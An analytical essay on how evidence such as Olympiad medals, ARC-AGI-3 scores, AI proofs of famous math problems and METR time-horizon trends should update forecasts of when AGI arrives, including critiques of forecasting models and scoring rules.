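In July 2025, experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for gold. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won their bet. Tournament forecasters had also given this result a low probability.

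Both models missed the sixth problem, the hardest by Christiano's rule, so his prediction about the hardest problem held. He had written in 2022 that a gold medal without the hardest problem would move him in the same direction, but somewhat less. By that statement, his probability of transformative AI by 2040 should have risen to somewhat under 40%. He had also listed what a gold medal would not show. For example, it would not show whether progress is gradual in fields where many people are already investing, because few people had been investing in automated proof.

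The bet was also about whose judgment to trust. Yudkowsky had given a gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so Christiano proposed that a gold medal should count as one bit of credit for Yudkowsky, doubling his weight relative to Christiano's. Without a gold medal, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit. He later agreed with a commenter that doubling was too much, since neither he nor Yudkowsky had studied the question carefully.

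Others had much more ambitious bridge premises. The bettor in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* thought little of fundamental importance would be left once AI could beat people at mathematics. An Olympiad gold medal is a long way from that, since professional mathematicians work on unsolved problems.

The method also mattered here. Google's earlier system AlphaProof had solved four of the six problems in 2024, but it could only write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. It solved the hardest of the four with a long case-by-case analysis that people would find tedious to read. *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, published by the research organization Epoch AI before the 2025 contest, therefore warned that we might learn nothing from another AlphaProof medal. It also raised the possibility that AlphaGo's most celebrated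 move had been less insightful than it looked.

The 2025 models wrote their proofs in ordinary language. The OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in Simon Willison's blog post *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, said that OpenAI's model had no tools or internet access and the same time limits as the contestants. He also said that OpenAI had not relied on a "narrow, task-specific methodology". In this respect, the result resembles AlphaGo's victory more than Deep Blue's.

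Epoch AI had forecast a 5% chance that a language model would either produce a creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6, which are usually the hardest. Both models solved problem 3. Yet Epoch AI's next article, *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), concluded that the medals revealed little about new abilities. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, had given problem 3 a difficulty rating of only 25, compared with 50 for problem 6. An AI system had already solved a problem rated 30 that spring, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40.

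Epoch AI had said beforehand that a medal would mean little until someone had examined the particular problems, and Chen's ratings support its reading of them. But it had also written that solving problem 3 or 6 would be a leap forward in writing proofs "at a minimum", without making an exception for an easy problem 3, and it had expected the best language model to solve most likely about three problems, not five. Anyone who held those views should have become somewhat more optimistic about AI.

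Epoch AI did find that the medals matter outside mathematics in one respect, because they showed that AI can be reliable in at least one kind of work where people recognize a good answer but a computer can't easily confirm it. No program can automatically check a proof in ordinary language, but experts agree on what makes one valid. The models could submit only one answer to each problem, and all five proofs were free of logical gaps.

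### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of simple games without instructions. Players have to experiment to learn what their actions do and what the goal is. ARC Prize, the organization that runs the test, found that people could solve every game. When it launched the test in March 2026, the best AI models scored below 1%.

| Date in 2026 | AI model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
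| March | Best models at launch | Under 1% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

All the named models are OpenAI's. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the November figures come from Mowshowitz, who quotes ARC Prize. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write as it plays. The adapted setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using them.

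The low score in July was partly a result of the test conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a longstanding problem in mathematics, so OpenAI was puzzled that it did badly at simple games. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), scores tripled once the model could keep its reasoning and condense its history. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the official test the model lost its reasoning after every action. ARC Prize answered that it tests every company's models the same way to keep the comparison fair.

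The adapted setup is better for finding out what AI can do, because people who use AI for real work can let it keep its earlier reasoning. To measure progress, we should compare scores from the same setup. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports, including its own, set GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the two scores came from different setups. The improvement on the standard setup was still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months.

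ARC Prize, which created the test, had explained in advance how to interpret a high score. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and uses its tests to look for gaps between AI and that standard. If AI can't do a task that people find easy, it is not yet AGI, but mastering the task closes only one gap, and others may remain. ARC Prize has always planned to replace each test with a harder one, so it didn't come up with the latest replacement to explain away a high score.

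GPT-6 Astra's approach to the games looks fairly general. It worked out the rules of each unfamiliar game, wrote them as short logical statements in its own notation, and used them to plan. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The adapted setup gave it a better memory but no information about the games.

In July, ARC Prize gave a team called Tufa Labs first place in the early stage of a competition for open-source entries. The team's entry was a small language model that treated each game as a programming problem. By December the team had won the competition with 72.56% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). If a system built for the competition can roughly match a leading general model's score on the standard setup, a score around 70% doesn't require general ability, though the two results may not be strictly comparable.

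In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) called the result impressive but rejected the suggestion by OpenAI's Greg Brockman that it proved AGI. Marcus thinks the main question is how robust the ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Success at the games can't show whether he is right, because they have fixed rules, wait for the player to move and make it clear when a level is over. Someone running a business or a laboratory often has none of these advantages. The result is good evidence that AI can quickly learn an unfamiliar system with clear rules, but weaker evidence about how well it can do open-ended work.

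The speed of the change also matters when people use a present failure to argue that AGI is far off, because they need a reason to think the failure will last. In March, AI did fall short of AGI, but its inability to play games that people find easy lasted only about six months.

### The open problems in mathematics

In 2026 AI began to solve famous math problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. In May it disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. In September OpenAI's model settled a question about the equations for fluid flow, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that only one of the seven had been solved before. In October OpenAI released solutions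 to hundreds of other problems. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes another AI proof from that month, which human experts had already managed to understand.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which tightly limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code and that two organizations that develop Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day.

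Only three months earlier, Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain points, called zeros, all lie on one line. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), a staff member asked it to attempt the problem in August, and it made progress on a related one instead. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis itself as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". Even if that was accurate about the mathematics, it was a poor guide to how soon AI would find a proof.

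The August result also shows how first successes can mislead. Claude set out to prove one thing and succeeded at another, which became news because it turned out to be possible. Many of the problems solved in October may likewise have been easier than their reputations suggested. This explanation fits the Riemann hypothesis less well, because the Clay Institute had put it on a short list in 2000. The neuroscientist who writes as Neuroskeptic adds that after the September result, mathematicians still expected the hypothesis to be far harder than the problem about fluids.

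Hardly anyone seems to have written down beforehand what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would imply about AGI. Predictions of when AI would prove it were far off. Neuroskeptic (2026), in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, reports second-hand that a few weeks earlier experts had been talking about AI perhaps proving it by 2050. If so, the proof is a reason to distrust confident claims that AI will take decades to do something. It is only indirect evidence about AGI, since the experts may have misjudged only AI's progress in mathematics.

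Alpöge worked with Claude, a general model that people also use to write software and answer questions about almost anything, whereas Deep Blue could only play chess. By his account, he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes his remark that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Neuroskeptic points out that other AI systems produced serious proofs that month with no human input.

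Neuroskeptic also explains why other sciences may not advance as quickly. With Lean, an AI system can try a vast number of approaches and check whether each step is correct. A biologist has no equivalent, because experiments are slow and the data are never certain. A lack of mathematical proofs also rarely holds back biology, though it often holds back physics. The mathematics results are therefore strong evidence that AI will do well where a computer can check the answers, which includes much of programming and some AI research. They are weaker evidence about work that depends on slow experiments or on other people.

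Even so, they should move most forecasts of AGI earlier, as they did Patel's. Proving something takes ideas worth trying as well as checking, and skeptics had often thought AI couldn't come up with such ideas. The Olympiad medals also showed that a model can write sound proofs without a program to check them. The change should be large for a forecaster who thinks AGI will depend mostly on good ideas, and small for one who thinks it will depend mostly on experience of the physical world.

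Some mathematicians have compared these events to the famous games. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Tristan Buckmaster, who worked on the fluid problem, calling that result a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares the November proof to the most celebrated move of AlphaGo's match. Both comparisons express what it's like for a profession when a machine overtakes it. AlphaGo is the better comparison of method, because the models that solved these problems can do many other things.

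### When people move the goalposts

After AI reaches a milestone, people often decide that it meant less than they had thought. Those who expected a chess champion to need general intelligence, for example, had good reason to change their minds once they saw how Deep Blue worked. But people can also invent a new requirement just to avoid admitting that AI is closer to AGI than they had believed, and the two kinds of revision can sound the same.

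Someone who discounted AI's success at chess, Go and the Olympiad can expect to discount the next milestone too once AI reaches it. So they shouldn't cite AI's failure to reach that milestone yet as evidence that AGI is distant.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede respond to the Riemann result by arguing that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight, and that 17 million lines of code do not meet that standard. Others had said something similar before November, so this is not clearly a case of moving the goalposts. McBurnett quotes a summer lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao urged his colleagues to put less emphasis on producing proofs and more on understanding them. Kevin Buzzard, another mathematician, said after the announcement that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". This concern about the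 purpose of mathematics is serious, but it has little bearing on AI timelines, because an AI system still helped establish something that nobody had been able to establish in 167 years.

The best way to tell learning from evasion is to write the bridge premise down beforehand, including the methods that would make a success less impressive. Suppose a forecaster who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within five years chooses a milestone for next year and writes:

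| Result | Chance of it | New forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI succeeds by a general method | 15% | 40% |
| AI succeeds by a method built for the task | 10% | 22% |
| AI fails | 75% | about 16% |

Once the other figures are chosen, the averaging rule determines the last one. If AI succeeds with a program built for the task, the forecaster can move to 22% without seeming to make an excuse. If a general model succeeds and the forecaster stays at 20%, readers can ask what has changed since the table was written. Marcus could do the same for his expectation that AI will struggle with open-ended work by naming a few such tasks, a deadline and how far success would move his forecast.

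## Dates derived from trends and models

A measured trend gives forecasters many results to learn from, rather than the single result a milestone provides, and a way to calculate a date. They choose a measure of what AI can do, estimate how fast it is growing, decide what level counts as the target capability, and calculate how long the trend will take to reach that level. Anyone who doubts the date can then check each of these steps for errors.

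### A worked projection

The most widely used measure is METR's time horizon. METR first finds out how long each task takes people, usually by timing several skilled professionals and averaging the attempts that succeed. AI models then attempt the same tasks, six times each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organization fits a curve to each model's results. In its simplest form, the curve is:

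logarithm of the odds of success = a − b × log₂(task length)

More capable models have a higher *a*, and *b* sets how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success. If *a* is 6, *b* is 1 and lengths are in minutes, the time horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. Such a model has a 73% chance of success on tasks half as long and a 27% chance on tasks twice as long.

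Plotting each model's time horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date gives points close to a straight line, which means the time horizon has been doubling at fairly regular intervals. METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models.

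Suppose we want to know when it will reach a working month, or 167 hours. The formula is:

wait = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present time horizon)

Going from 27 hours to a working month is a 6.2-fold increase, or 2.6 doublings. This takes about 9 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months, and about 18 if each takes seven, the average pace from 2019 to 2025. The table gives the resulting dates, and those for two longer thresholds.

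| Threshold | Doublings needed | Date at 3.6 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | October 2028 | July 2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 9.5 | September 2029 | June 2032 |

Ten working years is 120 times as long as a working month, but at the faster pace AI reaches the longer threshold only two years later. Even a large error in the threshold therefore moves the forecast date relatively little. If the doubling time is wrong, however, the whole wait changes in proportion, so the error in years grows with the distance to the threshold.

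### Whether the numbers are comparable

The 27-hour and 3.6-month figures come from the same report, but the 27-hour figure is based on new, harder tasks. METR needed them because the best AI models could already do most of the old ones. METR had warned that the old tasks couldn't give reliable time horizons above 16 hours.

Calculating a doubling time across the change in tasks does not measure progress, because it combines results from two different tests. For example, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours on the old tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Going from 12 hours in February to 27 in November is 1.2 doublings in about nine months, which suggests a doubling time of nearly eight months. Starting from 5.3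 hours gives a doubling time of under four months, while starting from 66 hours implies that the time horizon fell.

Even a small change to the test can alter the trend. In January 2026 METR replaced its original task collection, Time Horizon 1.0, with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1. METR (2026) acknowledged that this slightly changed what it was estimating. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven AI systems that METR had measured on both collections. One doubling on the old collection corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). A seven-month doubling time on the old tasks would therefore be about 5.8 months on the new ones, without any change in AI. The switch may explain some of the apparent acceleration, but far too little to account for a drop in doubling time from seven months to 3.6.

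The human completion times are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that METR lacked a valid measurement for 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate for those. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend to include such uncertainties. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would raise or lower every time horizon by a factor of 2.3.

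This is reassuring for a distant threshold, because the date depends mostly on the doubling time. The error matters more for a working month, which is only 2.6 doublings away. If an error of that size affected the newest result, the true figure could be from 12 to 62 hours, and AI could take from 5 to 14 months to reach a working month at the faster pace. ErnestScribbler also couldn't test whether METR had found stronger people for its harder tasks. If it had, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and AI's true progress would be faster than METR reports.

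Doubling the length of tasks that AI can complete may also be harder at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task was for AI and compared that with how long it took people. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

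GPT-4, released in 2023, had a time horizon of about 4 minutes, so AI was crossing this easy stretch over the following two years. A trend fitted through that period makes AI's improvement look faster than it was. Today's best models are well past the stretch, and Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty beyond it rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length. Their data contain few long tasks, so it is unknown whether this pattern continues up to tasks that take a working month.

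### Which curve to extend

Extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart assumes that growth will continue at the same rate. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) instead fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's results for 15 leading models. Growth on such a curve is fastest at the midpoint and slows afterward. The midpoint of their fitted curve was June 6, 2025, eight months before they published.

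This curve turned out to be wrong. An S-shaped curve of this kind levels off at twice its midpoint height. GPT-5, which came out that August, had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the ceiling should have been no more than about five hours. Even the lower end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon is above that.

Ge and colleagues' curve had fitted the old data well partly because they measured errors in minutes. The few models with the longest time horizons therefore dominated the result, and six years of earlier doublings hardly mattered. METR measures proportional errors, which gives each doubling equal weight. Ge and colleagues said that continued exponential growth was plausible and that they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were.

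Ge and colleagues also make a more general argument, which has held up better. They suggest that each new AI technique may follow its own S-shaped curve, starting to improve quickly as the previous one levels off. They prove that several such curves multiplied together can look exponential until the last one passes its midpoint. In their account, basic language models slowed in late 2024, but training models to reason before answering kept progress going. If they are right, anyone who extends the exponential is assuming that new breakthroughs will keep arriving in time to sustain it.

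*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, gives a reason to expect a slowdown. It estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, and attributed the pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Companies could increase this training very quickly while it was a small part of their spending on computation. Once it is a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the total. The post forecast this limit for 2026 or 2027. METR's doubling time was still 3.6 months in November, so the slowdown had not appeared by then. The reason for expecting it remains, though, and a forecaster should give some weight to the right-hand column of the table.

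### What a month-long time horizon would mean

To turn this projection into a date for AGI, a forecaster needs a bridge premise about which time horizon would be enough.

METR gives three reasons why a time horizon of eight hours doesn't mean that AI can do everyone's job for a day, and the same reasons apply to a time horizon of a month. The people METR times are new to each task, as a freelancer would be, and an experienced employee would often be quicker. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects time horizons in other kinds of work to differ by factors of ten or more. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that a program can't score.

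A 50% success rate can also combine tasks that a model always completes with tasks that it always fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model with a month-long time horizon might similarly fail at many month-long projects no matter how many times an employer ran it.

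*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures on real work inside OpenAI and Google with the same models' expected time horizons on METR's tasks. At an 80% success rate, the expected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because the expected horizons were estimated from a broader index of AI capability.

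A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 18 months at the faster pace. If AI improves at real work as quickly as it does on tests, real work stays 18 months behind, and AI reaches the working month in early 2029 instead of September 2027. Naam found that AI improved much more slowly at real work than on tests, at least at OpenAI between June and October. If that pattern held, the lag would keep growing, and a date from METR's trend could be many years too early for jobs in general. Four months is a short period, though, and employees may have been giving AI harder work as it improved.

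How much this matters depends on the capability being forecast. METR's tasks are fairly close to the work an Automated Coder would do, and a company could reorganize its projects into pieces that suit AI. A forecast of AI that can do every job relies much more on the assumption that skill at software will carry over to other work.

### An audit of the record

Costa compared METR's two collections as part of a wider audit of whether the public record up to August 12, 2026, could support dated forecasts. The record included both a METR time horizon and an estimate of the computation used in training for only seven of the 62 AI systems audited.

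AI ability may depend more closely on computation than on calendar time. Sarma and colleagues describe scaling laws, under which each doubling of a key input, such as computation, improves a model's performance by a consistent fraction. Someone who knew how time horizons rise with computation could work out what would happen if companies stopped increasing their spending, which a trend over calendar time can't show.

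The gaps in the data are systematic. All 35 downloadable systems had estimates of training computation, but none had a METR time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no estimate of training computation, including all those released in 2026. These estimates are therefore missing for the systems whose progress people most want to predict.

Costa also counted 71 substantive quantitative results, 52 of which (73%) came from METR's time horizon program. These are apparently two readings for each of 26 systems, one at 50% success and one at 80%. A flaw in METR's tasks could affect all 52, so they shouldn't count as 52 independent pieces of evidence. Costa calculated that results this concentrated are equivalent to having fewer than two equally important sources.

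The audit has a single author, and its 62 systems are a selected sample. A different selection could easily have produced a lower share for METR. The selection is less likely to explain the shortage of systems with both kinds of data, because companies have become more secretive about computation. Costa asks forecasters to state which version of a test they used, how they linked it to earlier versions and how well their method would have predicted past results.

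### Biological anchors

In 2020, long before METR measured any time horizons, Cotra tried to forecast AGI by comparing the computation it would need with the amount companies would be able to use. Her report for Open Philanthropy became known as "biological anchors" because she based her estimates of the requirement on biology. One estimate was based on the computation a human brain does, and another on all the computation animals' brains have done during evolution. She gave each estimate a weight, and the combined forecast centered on the 2050s.

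Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reviews how each part of Cotra's forecast has done. Cotra multiplied the expected growth in companies' spending, in computation per dollar, and in the efficiency of algorithms to project what forecasters call effective compute. She was close on spending and prices, so she more or less predicted the boom in data centers. She was also right that AI would keep improving fairly smoothly as effective compute grew.

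But she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year. Data from Epoch AI put the actual figure at about 200%, a tripling each year. Companies also began to train their models for longer, which she hadn't allowed for. In all, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

A simplified calculation shows how much difference this makes. Alexander estimates that in 2020 AGI was around twelve orders of magnitude away, a factor of a trillion.

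| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|
| 3.6-fold, as Cotra expected | 22 |
| 8.3-fold, with only the algorithms corrected | 13 |
| 10.7-fold, as it turned out | 12 |

Cotra's own dates were more than 22 years away because she expected spending to slow eventually. Correcting her figure for algorithms shortens the wait by nine years, and correcting everything else shortens it by one more. If AGI needs ten times as much computation as she thought, that adds only about a year at the actual rate of growth. The weakest part of her forecast was therefore the figure for algorithms, not the biological estimates that many critics had attacked.

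Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was a study of six image-recognition systems, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She assumed a slower rate for AGI, partly because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow test but not for a system nobody has built. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones, and the image test had become easy.

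The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed at the time how little research supported this number. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out that the model used single values for several important inputs when it should have used ranges. This made its final forecast too confident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median forecast.

Alexander reports that John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model and moved its predicted date from 2043 to 2030. Alexander regards this as a success because 2030 is close to what many forecasters now believe. But many of them rely on the same trends in computation, so their agreement adds little. Events so far have tested only the growth rates, and Cotra's estimates of how much computation AGI needs remain untested because AGI has not arrived.

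### The AI 2027 model

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Alexander and two colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, along with a model that forecast when AI would become a "superhuman coder". Such an AI could do the work of an AI company's best programmers faster, and cheaply enough for the company to run many copies.

One version extended METR's trend until the time horizon was long enough. Another estimated when AI would master a test of research engineering, then added time for each difference between the test and the real job. Both allowed for AI speeding up its own development, and both made 2027 one of the most likely years.

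In June 2025 the physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique. It concentrated on a curve to which the forecasters had given substantial weight, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, and so on. Even an endless series of these doublings has a finite total:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

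On this curve, AI can do tasks of any length within four years, regardless of what it can do today. The table compares the curve with ordinary exponential growth, in which every doubling takes 4.5 months, and leaves out the model's other adjustments.

| Time horizon at the start | Months to a working year, exponential | Months to a working year, accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 49 | 31 |
| 1 minute | 76 | 37 |
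| 1 second | 103 | 41 |

An AI limited to one-second tasks would have 3,600 times as far to go as one that could manage hour-long tasks, but on the accelerating curve it would arrive only ten months later. titotal concluded that the early dates depended much more on the choice of curve than on METR's measurements. The curve was also a poor fit to METR's results for older models.

Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted some specific criticisms and corrected the model, but defended the accelerating curve. Someone who can complete a one-year project probably needs few new skills to complete a two-year one, so later doublings may be easier. And if AI ever matches people at tasks of every length, its time horizon will be infinite, which steady doubling can never achieve. They also thought a rough model was a better guide to action than no model.

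Their argument is a good reason to expect acceleration at some point, but it doesn't show that acceleration had begun by 2025 or that each doubling should take 10% less time than the one before. The table is unfair to them in one respect, though. If AI could still manage only one-second tasks, its time horizon would probably not be doubling every 4.5 months, and the model's result did depend on the doubling time. With a first doubling of seven months, the limit would have been 70 months instead of 45.

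The time horizon has grown faster since then, which fits an accelerating curve better than a constant seven-month doubling time. But a single change to a faster, steady pace would explain this equally well. Alexander sees such a change around 2024, when companies began to let models use more computation while answering. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the doubling time should fall from 3.6 months to about 2.7 by the time the horizon reaches one working month. It should stay near 3.6 if there was only one change. METR's measurements in 2027 should help distinguish these explanations.

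### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model of December 2025, by some of the same forecasters, makes progress depend on causes as well as on the shape of a curve. It works as a loop:

1. AI companies' computing power and staff grow at rates the forecasters choose.
2. Coding work by people and AI combines with computing power to produce experiments. Extra coding helps less when computing power is scarce.
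3. "Research taste", which is skill at choosing experiments, determines how much the company learns from each one.
4. The results improve the company's algorithms, though each further improvement is harder to find.
5. Better algorithms and more computation increase effective compute, which makes AI better at coding and later gives it better research taste. This speeds up the second and third steps.

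The time horizon now depends on effective compute instead of the date, so it grows more slowly if companies stop buying chips. The Automated Coder arrives when the time horizon reaches a length that the forecasters choose. Later doublings can still be easier than earlier ones, but the user sets how much easier. Whether the loop then accelerates to superintelligence depends on whether research taste improves fast enough to offset ideas getting harder to find.

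In the *AI 2027* model, the forecasters assumed that AI would speed up research a good deal before it could do all the coding. Their main change to the inputs in the new model was to assume a smaller speedup, which was also the main reason its date for full coding automation was about three years later.

In 2026 they began to use evidence about this input. Kokotajlo's simple version in August started from an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up programmers. The November revision relied on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration.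 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

METR's range for the overall figure ran from 1.3 to 3. Progress that took three years at the old rate would take about 28 months at 1.3 times the speed, 18 months at twice the speed and a year at three times the speed, so even this measurement leaves the date quite uncertain. METR also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily check the figure and must largely trust METR's judgment.

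### How much the date depends on the data

A model's date is weak evidence if different measurements would have produced nearly the same date. For example, the accelerating curve in the *AI 2027* model gave nearly the same date whatever the present time horizon was. We can find such problems by changing one input at a time and recalculating the date, which is called sensitivity analysis.

Kokotajlo's version from August has only three inputs, so we can do this by hand.

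| Change to the model | Months from August 2026 to an Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| AI now makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, not 2 | 26 |
| An Automated Coder corresponds to 40 times normal speed, not 20 | 26 |
| The gain over normal speed doubles every ten months, not five | 42 |

Large errors in the estimates of the present or the threshold shift the forecast date by five months each. The growth rate matters far more, as it did for Cotra, and people can check it soon. If Kokotajlo is right, programmers at the leading companies should be about six times as fast as normal by August 2027. If they are only three times as fast, the gain will have taken a year to double, and at that pace the Automated Coder would arrive in late 2030 instead of spring 2028. Researchers can measure this speedup directly by timing programmers with and without AI.

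The threshold of twenty times normal speed is a guess about when a company could do without its programmers, and no such experiment can settle it. The first real evidence may come when a company tries. The time horizon required in the *AI Futures Model* is a similar guess. Adding detail elsewhere in a model can't make up for a guessed input, so the forecaster's final range should stay wide enough to allow for the guess being wrong.

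A model whose parts can be checked separately is also easier to correct. Cotra listed each growth rate separately in her report, so others could later find the one that was wrong, replace it and keep the rest. If she had published only a date in the 2050s, they would have learned much less from finding it implausible.

Agreement between models is informative only if they draw on different evidence. The *AI Futures Model* uses METR's time horizons, so when it and a simple extension of METR's trend give similar dates, the two results are closer to one piece of evidence than to two. Kokotajlo's calculation from programmers' speed is a somewhat better check because it doesn't use time horizons. It would be a stronger check if the speed estimates came from people who had no timeline forecast of their own.

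## How scored AI forecasts have turned out

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives, but forecasters have also predicted nearer events, such as AI's results on particular tests and AI companies' revenue. Many of those predictions have now come due. Their accuracy shows how well people foresee AI progress over a few years and gives some indication of whose longer forecasts to trust.

### Scoring a probability

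Forecasting tournaments usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, as *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) explains. The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The table gives the scores for an event whose true chance is 70%.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
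|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Forecasters get the best average score by stating the true chance. Someone who exaggerates that chance to 90% does no better than someone who says 50%.

Another common measure, the logarithmic score, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event happens, forecasts of 1% and 10% get fairly similar Brier scores (0.98 and 0.81), but the logarithmic score reflects that one forecaster thought the event ten times as likely as the other did.

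One miss is weak evidence about a forecaster under either rule, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10% to each of ten independent events. Two or more of them will happen 26% of the time, but four or more only about 1% of the time. Four surprises out of ten would therefore be strong evidence of bad calibration, unless a common cause made the events likely to happen together.

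Forecasts can be well calibrated without being informative. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated if half of them happen, but those forecasts don't help anyone predict which ones will.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. On four of these 38 questions, AI did much better than most participants had expected. The table shows the average probability that each group gave to the actual result.

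| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

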